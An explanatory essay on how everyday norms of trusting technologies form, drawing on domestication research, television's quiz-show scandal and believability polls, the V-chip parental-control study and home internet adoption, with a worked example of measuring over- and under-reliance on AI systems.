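# How everyday norms of trusting AI systems form, and where governance can intervene

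## How technologies become ordinary, and what appropriate trust means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do tasks people once thought needed human intelligence, such as answering questions, recognising speech or summarising the news. Anyone who uses such a system has to decide, often many times a day, whether to check its output before relying on it. People seldom make that decision from scratch, because they learn from family, classmates and colleagues what a sensible person does. Over time a group settles into a norm of trust, which is a shared expectation about when it is normal and acceptable to rely on a system without checking. Most people hold such a norm about pocket calculators and could not say when they adopted it.

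Norms about AI systems are younger and less settled, and governments, schools, companies and campaign groups are all trying to shape them. Their chances of success depend on how such norms form. Psychologists and engineers have worked on part of that problem by studying trust in machines. Media scholars have separately studied domestication, the process by which people fit a new technology into daily life and change along with it.

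### The household and its values

Domestication research began in Britain around 1990. Haddon (2007) recalls in *Roger Silverstone's legacies* that media scholars of the 1980s said a lot about how to interpret television programmes but had much less evidence about what viewers did with the set. Roger Silverstone, the media scholar whose projects Haddon joined, drew on anthropologists' studies of what possessions mean to their owners. He and his colleagues took the word "domestication" from the taming of wild animals and applied it to televisions, telephones and home computers.

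Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley (1992), in *Consuming Technologies*, built the framework on what they called the moral economy of the household, meaning the values and rules by which a home decides what to let in and how its members may use it. A household is an economy because its members earn, buy and share things, and a moral one because they do so by their own values, which may have little to do with the market's. Silverstone and his colleagues take money as a model, following the anthropologists Jonathan Parry and Maurice Bloch. Money earned in the marketplace changes its meaning once it enters the home, where people spend it with longer-term family purposes in mind. A television likewise changes from a commodity in the shop into something the family thinks of as "ours" and has rules for using.

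Media are harder for a household to manage than a refrigerator is. A television is both an object in the room and a channel that brings in the outside world, a double role known as double articulation. The family therefore has to regulate both the set and its contents. Parents decide who may watch what, and family members may complain about the telephone bill or worry about unwelcome calls.

Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley argue that people make a home partly to get what the sociologist Anthony Giddens called ontological security, a basic confidence that the world is as it appears to be. Familiar objects and regular hours supply much of this confidence, while media unsettle it by bringing in events and claims from places that nobody in the room has seen. If this account is right, some of what looks like confidence in a machine is confidence in the routine around it, and a device may come to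 seem dependable mainly because it is there every evening at six. Silverstone and his colleagues also think that households usually adapt a new technology to their own routines, as most did with the home computer, which arrived as a games machine, a teacher, an office tool and a possible threat to the family timetable.

### A wireless set, stage by stage

The 1992 chapter names four elements of domestication: appropriation, objectification, incorporation and conversion. Researchers later separated out an earlier element, commodification, and radio went through all five.

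Commodification is the stage before use, when makers, advertisers, teachers and the press tell people what a technology is for. Radio's makers changed their minds about this, according to *Design and the domestication of information and communication technologies* (Silverstone and Haddon, 1996), which draws on the design historian Adrian Forty. The Burndept receiver of 1924 had visible wires, valves and controls and looked like scientific equipment. For most buyers, a wireless was the first modern machine they had owned. When technical progress slowed and manufacturers could no longer outdo one another on performance, they turned to appearance. Gordon Russell designed wooden cabinets for the firm Murphy that fitted in with the furniture but still looked a little futuristic. Silverstone and Haddon call this pre-domestication, in which designers guess where people will keep an object and design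 it to suit. The cabinet made radio feel familiar but did not make the broadcasts any more truthful.

Designers can misjudge their buyers. In the early 1990s the Dutch company Philips launched CD-i, a disc player for interactive programmes, and expected it to appeal to people keen on self-improvement. Advertisers sold it as an enhanced television, its main British retailer associated it with audio CDs, and newspapers described it as a new dimension in home computing. Silverstone and Haddon looked at four early purchases, and within six months two of the buyers had passed the machine on or given up on it. Four purchases are too few to generalise from, but the case shows why commodification deserves separate treatment, since buyers came across several descriptions of CD-i before they saw the product.

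Appropriation is the stage at which a person or household takes on a technology and makes it their own. It starts before they buy anything. According to Radio World's *Echoes into the future*, a trade-press piece looking back at the late 1920s and 1930s, many couples had a "not in my living room" conversation about radio sets that resembled laboratory experiments, with glowing tubes and an aerial trailing out of the window. People can also refuse a technology at this stage. Haddon's (2006) *The contribution of domestication research to in-home computing and media consumption* reports that in 1990s Britain, many people in their sixties and early seventies regarded some new devices as simply not for them, and poor single parents often never considered a computer.

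Objectification means giving a technology a place, physical or on a screen, and so a meaning. A wireless in a handsome living-room cabinet was more of a family possession than a tangle of wires on a workbench. A technology's place also affects who can watch whom. Haddon describes parents who kept telephones, televisions and computers in the more public parts of the home to keep an eye on their children's use.

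Routinisation, originally called incorporation, is when a technology becomes part of people's daily habits and schedules. In *Listening to the Listeners*, Rubens, a former BBC radio producer, quotes an early radio listener who had taken to staying at home for the news and the talks "instead of going out to church". The listener said of the talks, "It may not be substantial knowledge, but it beautifies your life." This person had rearranged the week around the radio without thinking it an especially reliable source of knowledge. Rubens also found that men tended to control the set in the evenings and at weekends, and that in a few homes this was one means of coercion. When researchers write that "the household" trusts or welcomes a device, it may therefore be unclear which member they mean.

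Conversion is how people show, discuss or hide their use of a technology in front of outsiders, and it links private habits to public norms. A family with a modern-looking wireless in the front room could presumably expect visitors to notice it, because people then strongly associated radio with progress. The evidence is better for later devices. Some of the home-based teleworkers in Haddon's research kept their high-tech equipment on display so that visitors would see they had real jobs. Some middle-class households, by contrast, refused satellite dishes: "They'd think we're the type of people who watch TV all day!"

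That remark is an example of moral framing, which means judging some uses of a technology as proper and others as lazy, dangerous, shameful or cheating. No law or school rule backed it. The family never owned the technology, but it imagined how the neighbours would judge its use and regulated its own behaviour in advance.

The stages are harder to tell apart in a real household than in theory. Peil and Röser (2023), in *Conceptualizing Re-Domestication*, treat them as an open cycle whose elements shape one another. They credit Silverstone with adding commodification to the scheme in 2006, although he and Haddon had already used it ten years earlier to link design to domestication. The radio cabinet shows how the stages overlap, because its design responded to arguments couples had, before buying a radio, about where it should stand.

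### When settled use comes loose

When television became the main form of broadcasting in most homes, people kept listening to the radio, but it played a different part in their lives (Haddon, 2011, *Domestication analysis, objects of study, and the centrality of technologies*). This kind of phase is called re-domestication, in which people rework their established use of a technology because the technology, their lives or the rules have changed.

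The idea goes back to Knut Sørensen, one of a group of Norwegian researchers in Trondheim who developed domestication theory alongside British researchers. In 1994 Sørensen wrote of a "truce expressed in practical routines of use". The truce can break because needs change, because a device takes on a different meaning in the wider world, or because children grow up and couples separate. Haddon described the same pattern in 2003. People experiment, settle into a routine, and reassess what a device is for whenever new circumstances force them to. Peil and Röser define re-domestication more strictly. People must integrate a medium into domestic life anew, and the household's ways of communicating must change with it, so replacing a smartphone with a faster model does not qualify.

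Researchers disagree about what starts the process. Many link it to the arrival of something newer, as when Danish high school students moved their chatter to newer apps and kept text messages for practical matters and close ties. Peil and Röser, drawing on a panel study of German couples, put more weight on events such as a birth or a separation. Their review also covers users of the Chinese app WeChat who gave up its social feed for a while and returned with tighter limits on when and where they looked at it. The WeChat case is encouraging for anyone hoping to correct misplaced trust, because those users tightened their own habits after they were established.

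Law seems to change how households use a technology only slowly. West Germany licensed commercial television stations in 1984, but by Peil and Röser's account television became a bigger part of households' daily lives only about ten years later, once longer hours, more entertainment, remote controls and video recorders had met wishes that viewers already had. They conclude that new laws and new technology only create the potential for change, and that re-domestication starts with the people at home. That may be too strong for software. A firm can change a product's default settings overnight, and this changes how a household uses the product before anyone there has felt a need for the change.

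### Trust, reliance and norms

None of this settles whether a household was right to trust a technology it had adopted. Research on trust in machines is more useful for that question, provided that trust, reliance and norms are kept distinct.

Trust is an attitude. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, gives one of the field's most cited definitions, from a 2004 paper on automation by John Lee and Katrina See. They define trusting an agent as expecting it to help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting an answer, handing over a task or changing one's mind after advice. Lee and See held that trust guides reliance without fully determining it.

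In the usual psychological model of trust, people form an impression of how trustworthy a system is, that impression produces an attitude, and the attitude leads to action. Everett and colleagues describe how each link can fail. A reliable system can look untrustworthy, and an unreliable one can look trustworthy. People can say they trust a system and then not use it, perhaps because the risk feels too high, or say they distrust it and follow it anyway. In one cross-cultural study, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements by similar amounts with either kind of adviser.

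Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting AI. They argue that trust holds between people, because it involves counting on someone's good will, and a machine has none. On this view, people can rely on a chat program, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it. Everett and colleagues do not try to refute this argument. They reply that people treat AI systems as things they can trust regardless. Participants in one study found "I trust the AI" a natural thing to say and "I trust the moon" an odd one. That reply is enough for predicting behaviour, but a related worry remains, because talk of trustworthy machines can draw attention away from the companies that build them.

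A norm of trust differs from both attitude and behaviour because it concerns what people expect of one another. A driver may doubt the satnav and follow it anyway, because the passengers would find it strange to pull over and unfold a map. This driver has little trust in the satnav but relies on it because of the norm. Surveys rarely measure such norms. One global survey of 48,340 people found that almost half were willing to trust AI, and that people were more willing to trust it in health care than in recruitment and staff management or in systems that generate text and images. Those figures describe attitudes, but they don't show how often the respondents check an answer, or whether their colleagues would think them foolish for checking or for failing to.

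### Counting appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and not when it is wrong, is a better goal than more trust. Over-reliance is accepting a system's wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting its right output. Everett and colleagues warn researchers against assuming that more trust is a sensible goal by itself. They cite simulated flight tasks in which people who received AI recommendations made more errors than people who received none, both by doing the wrong thing and by failing to do the right one.

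Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user sees every answer and accepts 75 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System is right | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| System is wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

The over-reliance rate is 8 out of 20 wrong answers, or 40%, and the under-reliance rate is 5 out of 80 right answers, or about 6%. Mixing up the denominators hides the problem. The user accepts 83% of the answers from a system that is right 80% of the time, so trust seems to match merit almost perfectly, even though the user accepts two in five of the system's wrong answers.

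The user's choices are still better than chance. Someone who accepted 83 answers at random would on average accept 83% of the mistakes and reject 17% of the correct answers. Someone who accepted everything would have an under-reliance rate of zero and an over-reliance rate of 100%. Campaigns that only urge scepticism risk the opposite fault, because a user who rejects every answer never over-relies but loses 80 correct ones.

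Neither rate measures how much users say they trust the system. Two people could both produce exactly the table above but rate their trust differently on a scale from one to seven. One gives a two because she dislikes the system, but she is short of time and rejects answers only when she happens to know better. The other gives a six and also rejects answers only when he happens to know better. A poster that raised her rating to four, or lowered his to four, might not change any cell of the table.

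The table does not record whether users checked an answer before accepting it, yet a norm of trust is about accepting answers without checking. It also gives a wrong film date the same weight as a wrong drug dose. Filling it in requires knowing which 20 answers were wrong. Experimenters know this because they choose the questions, but ordinary users mostly do not, and even their impressions of a system's accuracy differ.

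### What domestication theory leaves out

Haddon, who has worked on domestication theory for decades, is open about most of its weaknesses. The evidence base is small, and each study Haddon ran took about a year. The first British project covered 20 nuclear families, and the next turned to teleworkers, single parents and the "young elderly". Much of the material was never widely read, so many later commentators seem to know only a single published case study. Long interviews can show why a family keeps the computer on the landing, but not how many families do, and people talking to a researcher also make their reasons sound neater than they were.

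Most of the studies were also set in homes. Norwegian researchers argued early for studying other settings, and later work looked at small businesses, where new tools have to fit existing work arrangements much as a television has to fit into a family's evening. There is therefore precedent for applying the stages to a classroom or a newsroom, though less than for applying them to the home.

The speed of change is a harder problem. The devices in the founding studies changed slowly enough for a household to get used to them. British families used home computers mainly for games through the early 1980s, and word processing took about a decade to overtake games. A wireless bought in one year worked the same way the next. A company can replace the model behind an AI system without changing the interface, so users may carry habits formed around one version over to another that is better or worse.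 The 40% in the worked example would then be out of date, and the user would have no particular reason to notice.

The theory's biggest gap, for judging trust, is accuracy. Domestication researchers studied what a device meant to people and what part it played in their lives. Haddon concedes that they paid less attention to its consequences, and his reviews of the field describe no study that scored whether a family was right to believe what it heard. The reliance table counts the eight bad answers a user accepted, but it doesn't show how accepting them came to seem normal. Together, the two approaches suggest what to ask about any technology people rely on, whether a television or a companion chatbot: where trust formed, who intervened and at which stage, and what changed afterwards in people's behaviour as well as in their survey answers.

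## Television: a trusted news source and a blocking device few parents used

Television became common in American homes within about a decade. Nearly 4 million homes had a set in early 1950. By January 1961, 47 million out of 53 million did, according to *The People Look*, Steiner's 1963 study of viewers' attitudes, which was funded by the network CBS. The average set was on for about five hours a day, and for six in some winter months. Watching seems to have become a habit. In 1960, Steiner's interviewers asked people about the last time their set broke down. A quarter had a working set again within half a day, and almost half within a day. "When it is out of order I feel like someone is dead," one viewer said. Yet when interviewers asked which of five things people would keep if they could have only one for two or three months, just 5% chose television, far behind cars and refrigerators.

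Broadcasters helped form the habit by fitting their schedules to household hours. Until 1957 the BBC showed nothing between six and seven in the evening so that parents could put their children to bed. With this gap, known as the toddler's truce, one broadcaster enforced a bedtime rule for every family at once. Peil and Röser add that Iceland had no television on Thursdays until the 1980s, to keep a day free for social life.

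Television drew widespread worry as well as a large audience. In 1938, before home television had properly begun, the essayist E. B. White predicted that "we shall stand or fall by TV", and by 1960 critics were asking whether it was ruining the nation's taste and morals. Steiner also covers complaints that sets served as baby-sitters, that programmes were a bad influence and that children watched passively, along with the rules parents made in response. Viewers as a whole were still fairly content. When Steiner asked which of five products satisfied them most, television programmes came second to cars and well ahead of films, popular music and women's fashions.

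Among Steiner's viewers, almost as many thought television presented the fairest and most unbiased news (29%) as thought newspapers did (31%). Answers differed more by education than by any other characteristic. Among the least educated, 47% said television gave them the clearest understanding of election candidates, compared with 18% of people who had studied beyond college.

### Rigged quizzes and steady trust

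Steiner's interviewers were at work only months after the quiz show scandal. In 1958 the networks had 24 quiz shows, and producers tried to make them look honest. Contestants answered from soundproof booths, and bank executives and armed guards delivered the sealed questions on air. History Matters' *A Sop to the Public at Large* is an edited transcript of testimony to Congress about one of these shows, *Twenty-One*. Herbert Stempel, a contestant for eight weeks in late 1956, testified that the producer Daniel Enright gave him the questions and answers before every appearance, picked out an ill-fitting suit for him, and coached him to stutter, sigh into the microphone and pat his brow. Enright eventually told him to lose to a challenger, Charles Van Doren, by missing the title of a film Stempel had seen three times. Viewers had no way to detect any of this, because the signs of honesty they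 could see were part of the show.

Van Doren confessed to a House subcommittee on 2 November 1959. A month later the pollster Elmo Roper sent interviewers to a cross-section of 2,000 adults. The Television Information Office, a new body run by the industry, had hired him to find out whether people were losing confidence in television, according to Broadcasting's *What Public Really Thinks of TV* (1959), a trade-magazine report. Roper asked people which version of a news story they would be most inclined to believe if radio, television, magazines and newspapers gave conflicting accounts. In the tentative count he gave the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, on 17 December, 32% chose newspapers, 30% television, 12% radio and 10% magazines. When he asked which version people would believe least, 9% named television and 24% named newspapers.

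In figures that Broadcasting printed from the same poll, 87% had heard of the investigation into quiz rigging. Most of the sample, 64%, called the practices very wrong but thought you couldn't condemn all of television because of them, while 25% saw little or nothing wrong and only 4% took them as proof of how bad television was. The poll also found that 45% believed some or all other kinds of programme used similar deceptions.

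Roper told the FCC that the public had kept a sane perspective, saying that a thrown fight does not convince people that all fights are fixed. It was reasonable to separate game shows from news bulletins, since nobody had shown that the news was rigged. But his poll was the first in its series and came after the scandal, so it cannot show whether confidence had fallen. Another firm, Sindlinger, polled before and after Van Doren's confession for *Broadcasting* magazine. The share of people who had changed their opinion of the industry rose from 18.9% to 50.9%. The firm did not explore how their opinions had changed, but some damage seems likely.

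If so, it did not last. Roper's organisation repeated the believability question for decades, and television took first place in 1961. The table combines figures from Gaziano and McGrath's *Measuring the Concept of Credibility* (1986) with 1960s figures from Jacobson's *Mass Media Believability*. Television's final figure for 1959 was one point lower than the figure Roper had given the FCC.

| Year of Roper survey | Would believe newspapers | Would believe television |
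|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 32% | 29% |
| 1961 | 24% | 39% |
| 1964 | 23% | 41% |
| 1967 | 24% | 41% |
| 1984 | 24% | 53% |

Newspapers' share fell mostly in the first two years. After that it hardly changed, and television's share grew as fewer people chose radio or magazines or had no opinion.

### The dispute over Roper's wording

The communication researchers Carter and Greenberg suspected that the questions were biased towards the industry that was paying for them. In *Newspapers or Television* (1965), they objected first to another Roper question, which asked where people got most of their news. Respondents could name several sources, so the answers did not show which one they used most. Carter and Greenberg also expected the believability question to favour television, because people who imagine two conflicting reports may side with the one that has pictures. And they doubted that magazines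 belonged on the list, since magazines report events much later.

To find out, they telephoned more than 500 adults around San Jose, California, and alternated between Roper's wording and their own. They were partly right about sources of news. When people could name only one main source, 44% chose newspapers and 32% chose television. With Roper's wording, which allowed more than one answer, the figures rose to 79% and 66%. Newspapers led with both wordings, but television gained proportionately more from Roper's.

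Carter and Greenberg did not find the bias they expected in answers about believability. With magazines removed from the list, television still led newspapers by 46% to 29%. Half the sample had first estimated what percentage of each medium's news they believed, averaging 82% for television, 77% for radio and 68% for newspapers. When this group then answered Roper's question, television's lead over newspapers grew to 53% against 22%. Carter and Greenberg concluded that Roper's question, if anything, favored newspapers.

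The survey's most useful result for studying domestication is the link between habit and trust. Of the people who got most of their news from television, 81% said they would side with television if news reports conflicted. Of those who relied mainly on newspapers, 48% would side with newspapers and 37% with television. Some people who believed newspapers explained that they hardly used anything else for news. The most common reason for believing television was that viewers could see the event happen. People may have trusted television because they watched it, or watched it because they trusted it, and a single survey cannot show which. Jacobson found similarly mixed loyalty in Wisconsin in 1966, where even people who named newspapers as most believable rated them less objective than television.

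Gaziano and McGrath made a stronger criticism of the question twenty years later. They asked it of a national sample and got the usual result, with television ahead by 52% to 25%. But when the same people rated each medium on several scales, the gap almost disappeared. About half rated newspapers highly for accuracy, about half did the same for television, and the ratings for fairness and trustworthiness were nearly as close. Roper's question makes people choose one medium, which can turn a slight preference into a two-to-one lead. Gaziano and McGrath also note that in a quarter of a century, apparently no researcher had asked people whether they had ever received conflicting reports. The polls are therefore good evidence that Americans came to prefer television's account of events, but weak evidence of how much more they believed it. They don't show whether those viewers were right, because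 nobody compared what they believed with what had happened.

### What Congress did about the quizzes

Rigging a quiz show in the 1950s was deceptive but not a crime, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Robert Kintner, the president of NBC, said his network had known nothing about the rigging and proposed making it a crime. A federal *Report on Deceptive Practices in the Broadcast Media* (1959) concluded that the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, already had enough power to eliminate most or all of the abuses.

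Congress passed the *Communications Act Amendments, 1960* anyway, and they became law on 13 September 1960. They made it a crime for anyone intending to deceive the audience to give a contestant secret help, persuade one to hold back, or knowingly broadcast a fixed contest. The penalty is a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The Act also tightened the rules requiring stations to announce who paid for what they broadcast. The ban on fixed contests is still federal law, according to the FCC's *Broadcast Contests* page.

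The law deserves little credit for the trust that Roper measured. He found television almost level with newspapers, and much less distrusted, nine months before the law passed. The big rise came between the 1959 and 1961 surveys, so on timing alone the law could have contributed, but television also changed in other ways in those two years. Under the Doerfer Plan, named after the FCC's chairman, the networks promised at least an hour of public-service programming in prime time every week (Broadcasting (1960) found advertising men surprisingly hostile to the plan). Time magazine reported that the networks were showing more information programmes than ever, partly from guilt over the quizzes and partly because of the presidential campaign. Viewers who saw more news and a televised election had reasons unrelated to contest rules to think better of television news.

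Carter and Greenberg's interviews support the same conclusion. They asked people why they believed the medium they had chosen. Only 4% of those who chose television gave answers to the effect that the medium has to be good, for instance because of libel laws or its large audience. The quiz law may well have served its purpose of keeping later quizzes honest, but there is no sign that viewers had it in mind when they decided whom to believe about the news.

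The industry did much of the repair itself, and viewers had to do nothing. Filmed series, many of them Westerns, replaced the prime-time quizzes. The networks blamed sponsors and outside producers, fought off heavier regulation and came out with more control over their schedules. *Broadcasting* asked stations, networks and their sales representatives whether audiences had shrunk, and they reported hardly any sign of it. They had an interest in saying so, but their reports fit Steiner's figures on how long the sets stayed on. The scandal and the clean-up changed the evening's programmes but not the habit of watching.

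### A chip in every new set

When Congress next tried to change how families watched television, it left the final step to parents. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required manufacturers to build in a V-chip, a device that reads a rating code in the television signal and blocks programmes above a level the parents have chosen. According to *The V-Chip and TV Ratings*, a briefing for Congress (Figliola, 2007), broadcasters feared smaller audiences and lost advertising but agreed under political pressure to devise the ratings, which first appeared on screen in January 1997. Critics complained that an age rating did not explain why a programme had received it, and that October most of the industry added letters for sex, violence, coarse language and suggestive dialogue. From January 2000, every new set with a screen of 13 inches or more had to contain the chip. Using it was optional, and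 by default it blocked nothing.

*Parents' Use of the V-Chip to Supervise Children's Television Use*, by Jordan and Woodard of the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, is the main study of the device. The researchers recruited 167 families with children aged seven to ten around Philadelphia and followed the 150 who stayed in the study from November 1999 to November 2000. By then most American parents had grown up with television, and the average family in the study owned four sets. The researchers randomly assigned the families to three groups. The first group, of 58 families, received a new 27-inch set with a V-chip, and researchers showed the mothers how to program it and explained the ratings. The second group, of 52 families, received the same set and a general tour of its features that covered the parental controls along with the colour settings and the sleep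 timer. The other 40 families received money but no television. The researchers disguised the purpose of the study, and only 11% of parents guessed it.

Five families in the last group bought a set with a V-chip during the year. Two of them realised they had one, and none used it. The other 110 families divided like this:

| | With training (58) | Without training (52) | All (110) |
|---|---|---|---|
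| V-chip on after a year | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Tried it, but off after a year | 26% | 17% | 22% |
| Never tried it | 64% | 77% | 70% |

Of the trained families, 36% tried the chip, compared with 23% of the others. Jordan and Woodard call this difference significant, but it is 21 families against 12, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide roughly one time in seven. It is clearer that few families were using the chip by the end, when six trained families and three untrained ones had it switched on.

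The families' explanations suggest why. More than a third said that their set could not block programmes by rating, although researchers had told them in person that it could. Only seven of the 110 mothers could name any of the ratings for children's programmes. To program the chip, a parent had to work through at least five menus, which disappeared if she was slow, and then lock the settings with a password. Several families missed the password step and never found out that their chip was blocking nothing. Only 27% of mothers thought they could set it to block violent programmes rated for adults. Among the families who never tried the chip, about a third said they did not need it, and 23% trusted their children to choose sensibly.

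### When someone else does the setting up

To remove the obstacle, the researchers then visited 28 of the families, programmed the chip as the parents wanted, and asked them to leave it on for a month. At the end, the mothers' median satisfaction score was 8 out of 10. Sixteen said they would be very likely to keep using it, seven somewhat likely, and two not at all likely.

The sixteen mothers were stating an intention to researchers who had just spent a month helping them, and Jordan and Woodard describe no later visit to see who had carried it out. Their answers therefore don't show that installation was the whole problem. The main study gives some reason to doubt that all sixteen followed through, because 14 of the 23 families who got the chip working that year chose to turn it off again. If the 28 families had behaved the same way, about eleven would still have had it on a year later.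 That is a rough guess, but it would be well above the main study's 8%, so having someone else set up the chip probably mattered a good deal.

The month was also an easy test, because most parents set the limit high, at programmes unsuitable for children under 14 or under 17, and the chip generally did not block the children's favourites. Children could often watch a blocked programme on another set in the house that had no V-chip. Several mothers complained that the chip let through commercials, trailers and news, which were among the things that worried them. The chip led a few mothers to look harder at what their children watched, which they had stopped questioning out of habit, and they changed their minds about certain shows.

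National surveys fit the Philadelphia results. In 2001, according to the Kaiser Family Foundation's *New V-Chip and TV Ratings Study Release* (2001), 40% of American parents owned a set with a V-chip but only 7% of all parents used one. NextTV's *Ratings top V-chips as screens* reported from the same survey that 53% of the owners did not know they had it. By 2004, according to Figliola, use had risen to 15% of parents, mostly because more parents knew they had a V-chip. Those who knew made up about 19% of all parents in 2001 and 36% in 2004, while the share of them who used it rose only from about 37% to 42%. Many more parents used the ratings themselves, with half having used them to guide their children's viewing. Parents could check a rating in a moment while choosing a programme, whereas setting up the V-chip took time with the manual.

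Parents who ignored the chip may not have lost much. *Deciphering the V-Chip* (2002) found that the industry gave its programmes reasonable age ratings but omitted the letters for violence, sex and language from the vast majority of programmes with such content. A parent who blocked everything marked as violent would have let through most of the violence and might have stopped checking. In 2007 the FCC judged that both the chip and the ratings had limited effectiveness. Control of the ratings is still disputed. *House Dems ‘Strongly Oppose’ FCC Attempts to ‘Censor’ Transgender Content* (Winslow, 2026) reports that 68 members of Congress told the FCC in June 2026 that it has no authority to prescribe guidelines for the ratings.

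The toddler's truce and the networks' removal of the quiz shows worked without requiring households to do anything. The V-chip law instead relied on each household to use a blocking tool after its viewing habits were already settled. Parental controls on chatbots raise the same difficulty. But a rule that applies to everyone limits parents' choices. British parents who wanted television at half past six in 1956 could not have it, and the V-chip's designers were trying to avoid that kind of restriction.

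### German television after 1984

Settled television habits can still change a great deal, as they did in West Germany, partly because of a change in the law. German viewers had no second public broadcaster until 1963, and until the early 1980s they could watch only in the late afternoon and evening. According to Peil and Röser, in the ten years or so between the licensing of commercial stations and television's re-domestication, people went from being curious about the unfamiliar formats to taking them for granted. Standard schedules now ran one programme into the next, and people had the television on at times when they had previously listened to the radio or used no medium at all. They left it on as background sound while they did the housework, or to feel they had company.

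The German law and the V-chip law each added an option to a familiar object without obliging anyone to use it. German viewers had only to turn on the set to get the longer hours and lighter programmes that many already wanted. American parents also had a wish that the law could meet, since 89% told the Kaiser Family Foundation in 2004 that they were at least somewhat concerned about what their children saw in entertainment media. But restricting what a child watched took effort and probably meant an argument. The two cases differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much, but it suggests that re-domestication is easier when the new arrangement requires less of people than the old one did.

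Routine use and trust can be measured separately, but often are not. In the German case, Peil and Röser trace the hours, rooms and uses of television, but they give no figures on whether viewers who now had it on all day believed the news on the commercial channels as readily as the news they had grown up with.

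## The home internet: courses, helpful relatives and labels

Families in Europe and North America began connecting their homes to the internet in the mid-1990s. Many parents bought a connection because they thought their children would need it for school, whereas television had come into the house as entertainment. *An Ethnographic Study of Internet Consumption in Ireland* (Ward, 2003) reports that 592,000 people in Ireland used the internet in 2000, about 16% of the population, up from 380,000 the year before. Between February 2001 and April 2002, Ward visited homes, a primary school and local organisations in a town north of Dublin that she calls Coastal Town.

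Several sources told Irish parents that a computer was good for children. The government's Information Society Commission, set up in 1997, wanted everyone to have internet access and an email address, and the European Commission paid for road shows about computers in schools. Most parents told Ward that they had bought or upgraded a computer for their children's education. "Its all the thing, isn't it?" said Anne, who upgraded because the schools were using computers so much. Many felt pressure and feared that their children would fall behind without a connection. Education was also a respectable reason to give outsiders. This was moral framing in favour of a technology, since connecting the house had become part of being a good parent.

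The pressure got families online, but they had to work out for themselves which websites to believe, and they did so cautiously. Most of Ward's participants avoided browsing, partly because it tied up the telephone line and partly because they thought most search results were irrelevant or unreliable. They went to addresses they already had, such as the BBC and the *Irish Times*. They were wary of typing in a credit card number, but bought books from Amazon because they considered it safe. They carried over the trust they already had in newspapers and broadcasters. That norm would have kept them away from a lot of rubbish, and probably from a lot of good information by people they had never heard of. They also looked up illnesses in medical journals and on bulletin boards, where a familiar name would have been less help.

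### The warm expert

Marie, a mother in Ward's study, did not know how to switch on a computer, though her husband and five children could all use one. "I was beginning to hear web addresses and email on radio," she said, but to her they were only words. She took a beginners' course at the community centre, saved up, and bought her own computer, the third in the house.

Marie chose a class although she had six possible teachers at home. Many other newcomers learned from someone they knew. Bakardjieva, in *The Internet in Everyday Life*, calls this person the warm expert, meaning a close friend or relative who knows more about computers than the newcomer and also knows the newcomer's life and interests. No manual contains that second kind of knowledge. One of Ward's households sailed and found the online shipping forecast more detailed than the one on the radio. A nephew who knew that his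 aunt sailed could show her that page first, and she would see at once how the internet could be useful to her.

The household expert on the internet was often a child. In the mid-1990s, Carnegie Mellon University's HomeNet project gave 48 Pittsburgh-area families free computers, internet subscriptions and technical help. Bakardjieva recounts that teenagers quickly became the authorities at home. Before the trial, the families had expected computers to be useful for schoolwork and household chores but not very useful for keeping in touch with people. Chatting soon became the main use, especially among the teenagers. A parent who bought a computer for homework could therefore end up learning about it from someone who mostly used it to talk to friends.

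Bakardjieva's concept is about relevance, and there is much less evidence on what newcomers learn from a warm expert about what to believe. None of these studies tested newcomers with a set of true and false pages. They probably learn something, though. Someone who is shown three websites by a trusted brother has a reason to believe those sites, but that reason is her trust in him, and he may know only a little more than she does. If he always clicks on the first search result, she will probably come to think of that as the normal way to look something up.

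Help can also keep people from learning. Some of the German women Peil and Röser discuss had relied on their male partners for most online tasks for years, partly because the men treated the internet as their own territory. After a separation or the partner's death, these women learned to use the internet themselves and made it part of their lives.

Warm experts are also unevenly spread. Scheerder's *Digital inequality between families with different socio-economic status* describes two broad ways Dutch families took up the internet. Highly educated people tended to assess each new device or service, read up on online threats and set up filters. Less educated people more often accepted the internet as it was and looked for someone to blame if something went wrong. The difference passed to the next generation, because children of highly educated parents usually had help when they first went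 online, while children of less educated parents usually had to start alone and were more likely to run into trouble. *Internet use in the home*, a related article based on interviews with the heads of 48 Dutch families, reports the same split at all four original stages of domestication. Some of the gap may come from the method, since people with more education are probably better at describing themselves to a researcher as critical users.

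Holden (2012), in *Life With or Without the Internet*, interviewed ten people in Britain and found a dependence on helpers similar to that in the Dutch findings. Rachel, a single mother, ran an online shop from home with technical help from people she already knew. She said she "just wouldn't have been able to do it" without them. Ten interviews for a master's dissertation are weak evidence, and Holden recruited four of the five interviewees with little or no internet use in Hull, a poorer city than London, where all the regular users lived.

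### Out of the spare room

The best record of how the internet became part of home life comes from Germany. Researchers interviewed 25 couples at home in 2008 and went back in 2011, 2013 and 2016. The couples were broadly middle class and aged 25 to 63 at the start. Because the first interviews also covered how each couple had got connected, the study includes the early years of the home internet.

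In 2008 most of the couples went online in a separate place, usually a study but sometimes a basement, a guest room or a niche in the hallway. Wireless connections had been available since 2002 and some couples owned laptops, but the laptops mostly stayed on the desk. The couples thought of the computer as a thing for work and wanted it out of the rooms where they relaxed. This arrangement suited people who went online a few times a week for a short while.

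Trouble began when couples went online more. In some homes one partner, usually the man, spent far longer on the internet than the other, and the couple argued about the evenings they no longer spent watching television together. Couples who were equally keen saw less of each other because they either took turns at one machine or sat at two machines in separate rooms.

So the couples changed where they went online. Some put a computer next to the television, one couple set up a shared work and dining room with two computers side by side, and others brought a laptop in from the study. By 2011 a slight majority had such an arrangement. Portable devices then overtook these arrangements. A few households were using the internet all over the home in 2011, most were in 2013, and by 2016 it was the couples' usual way of going online. They used it in bedrooms, in bathrooms and on balconies, and very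 often in front of the television.

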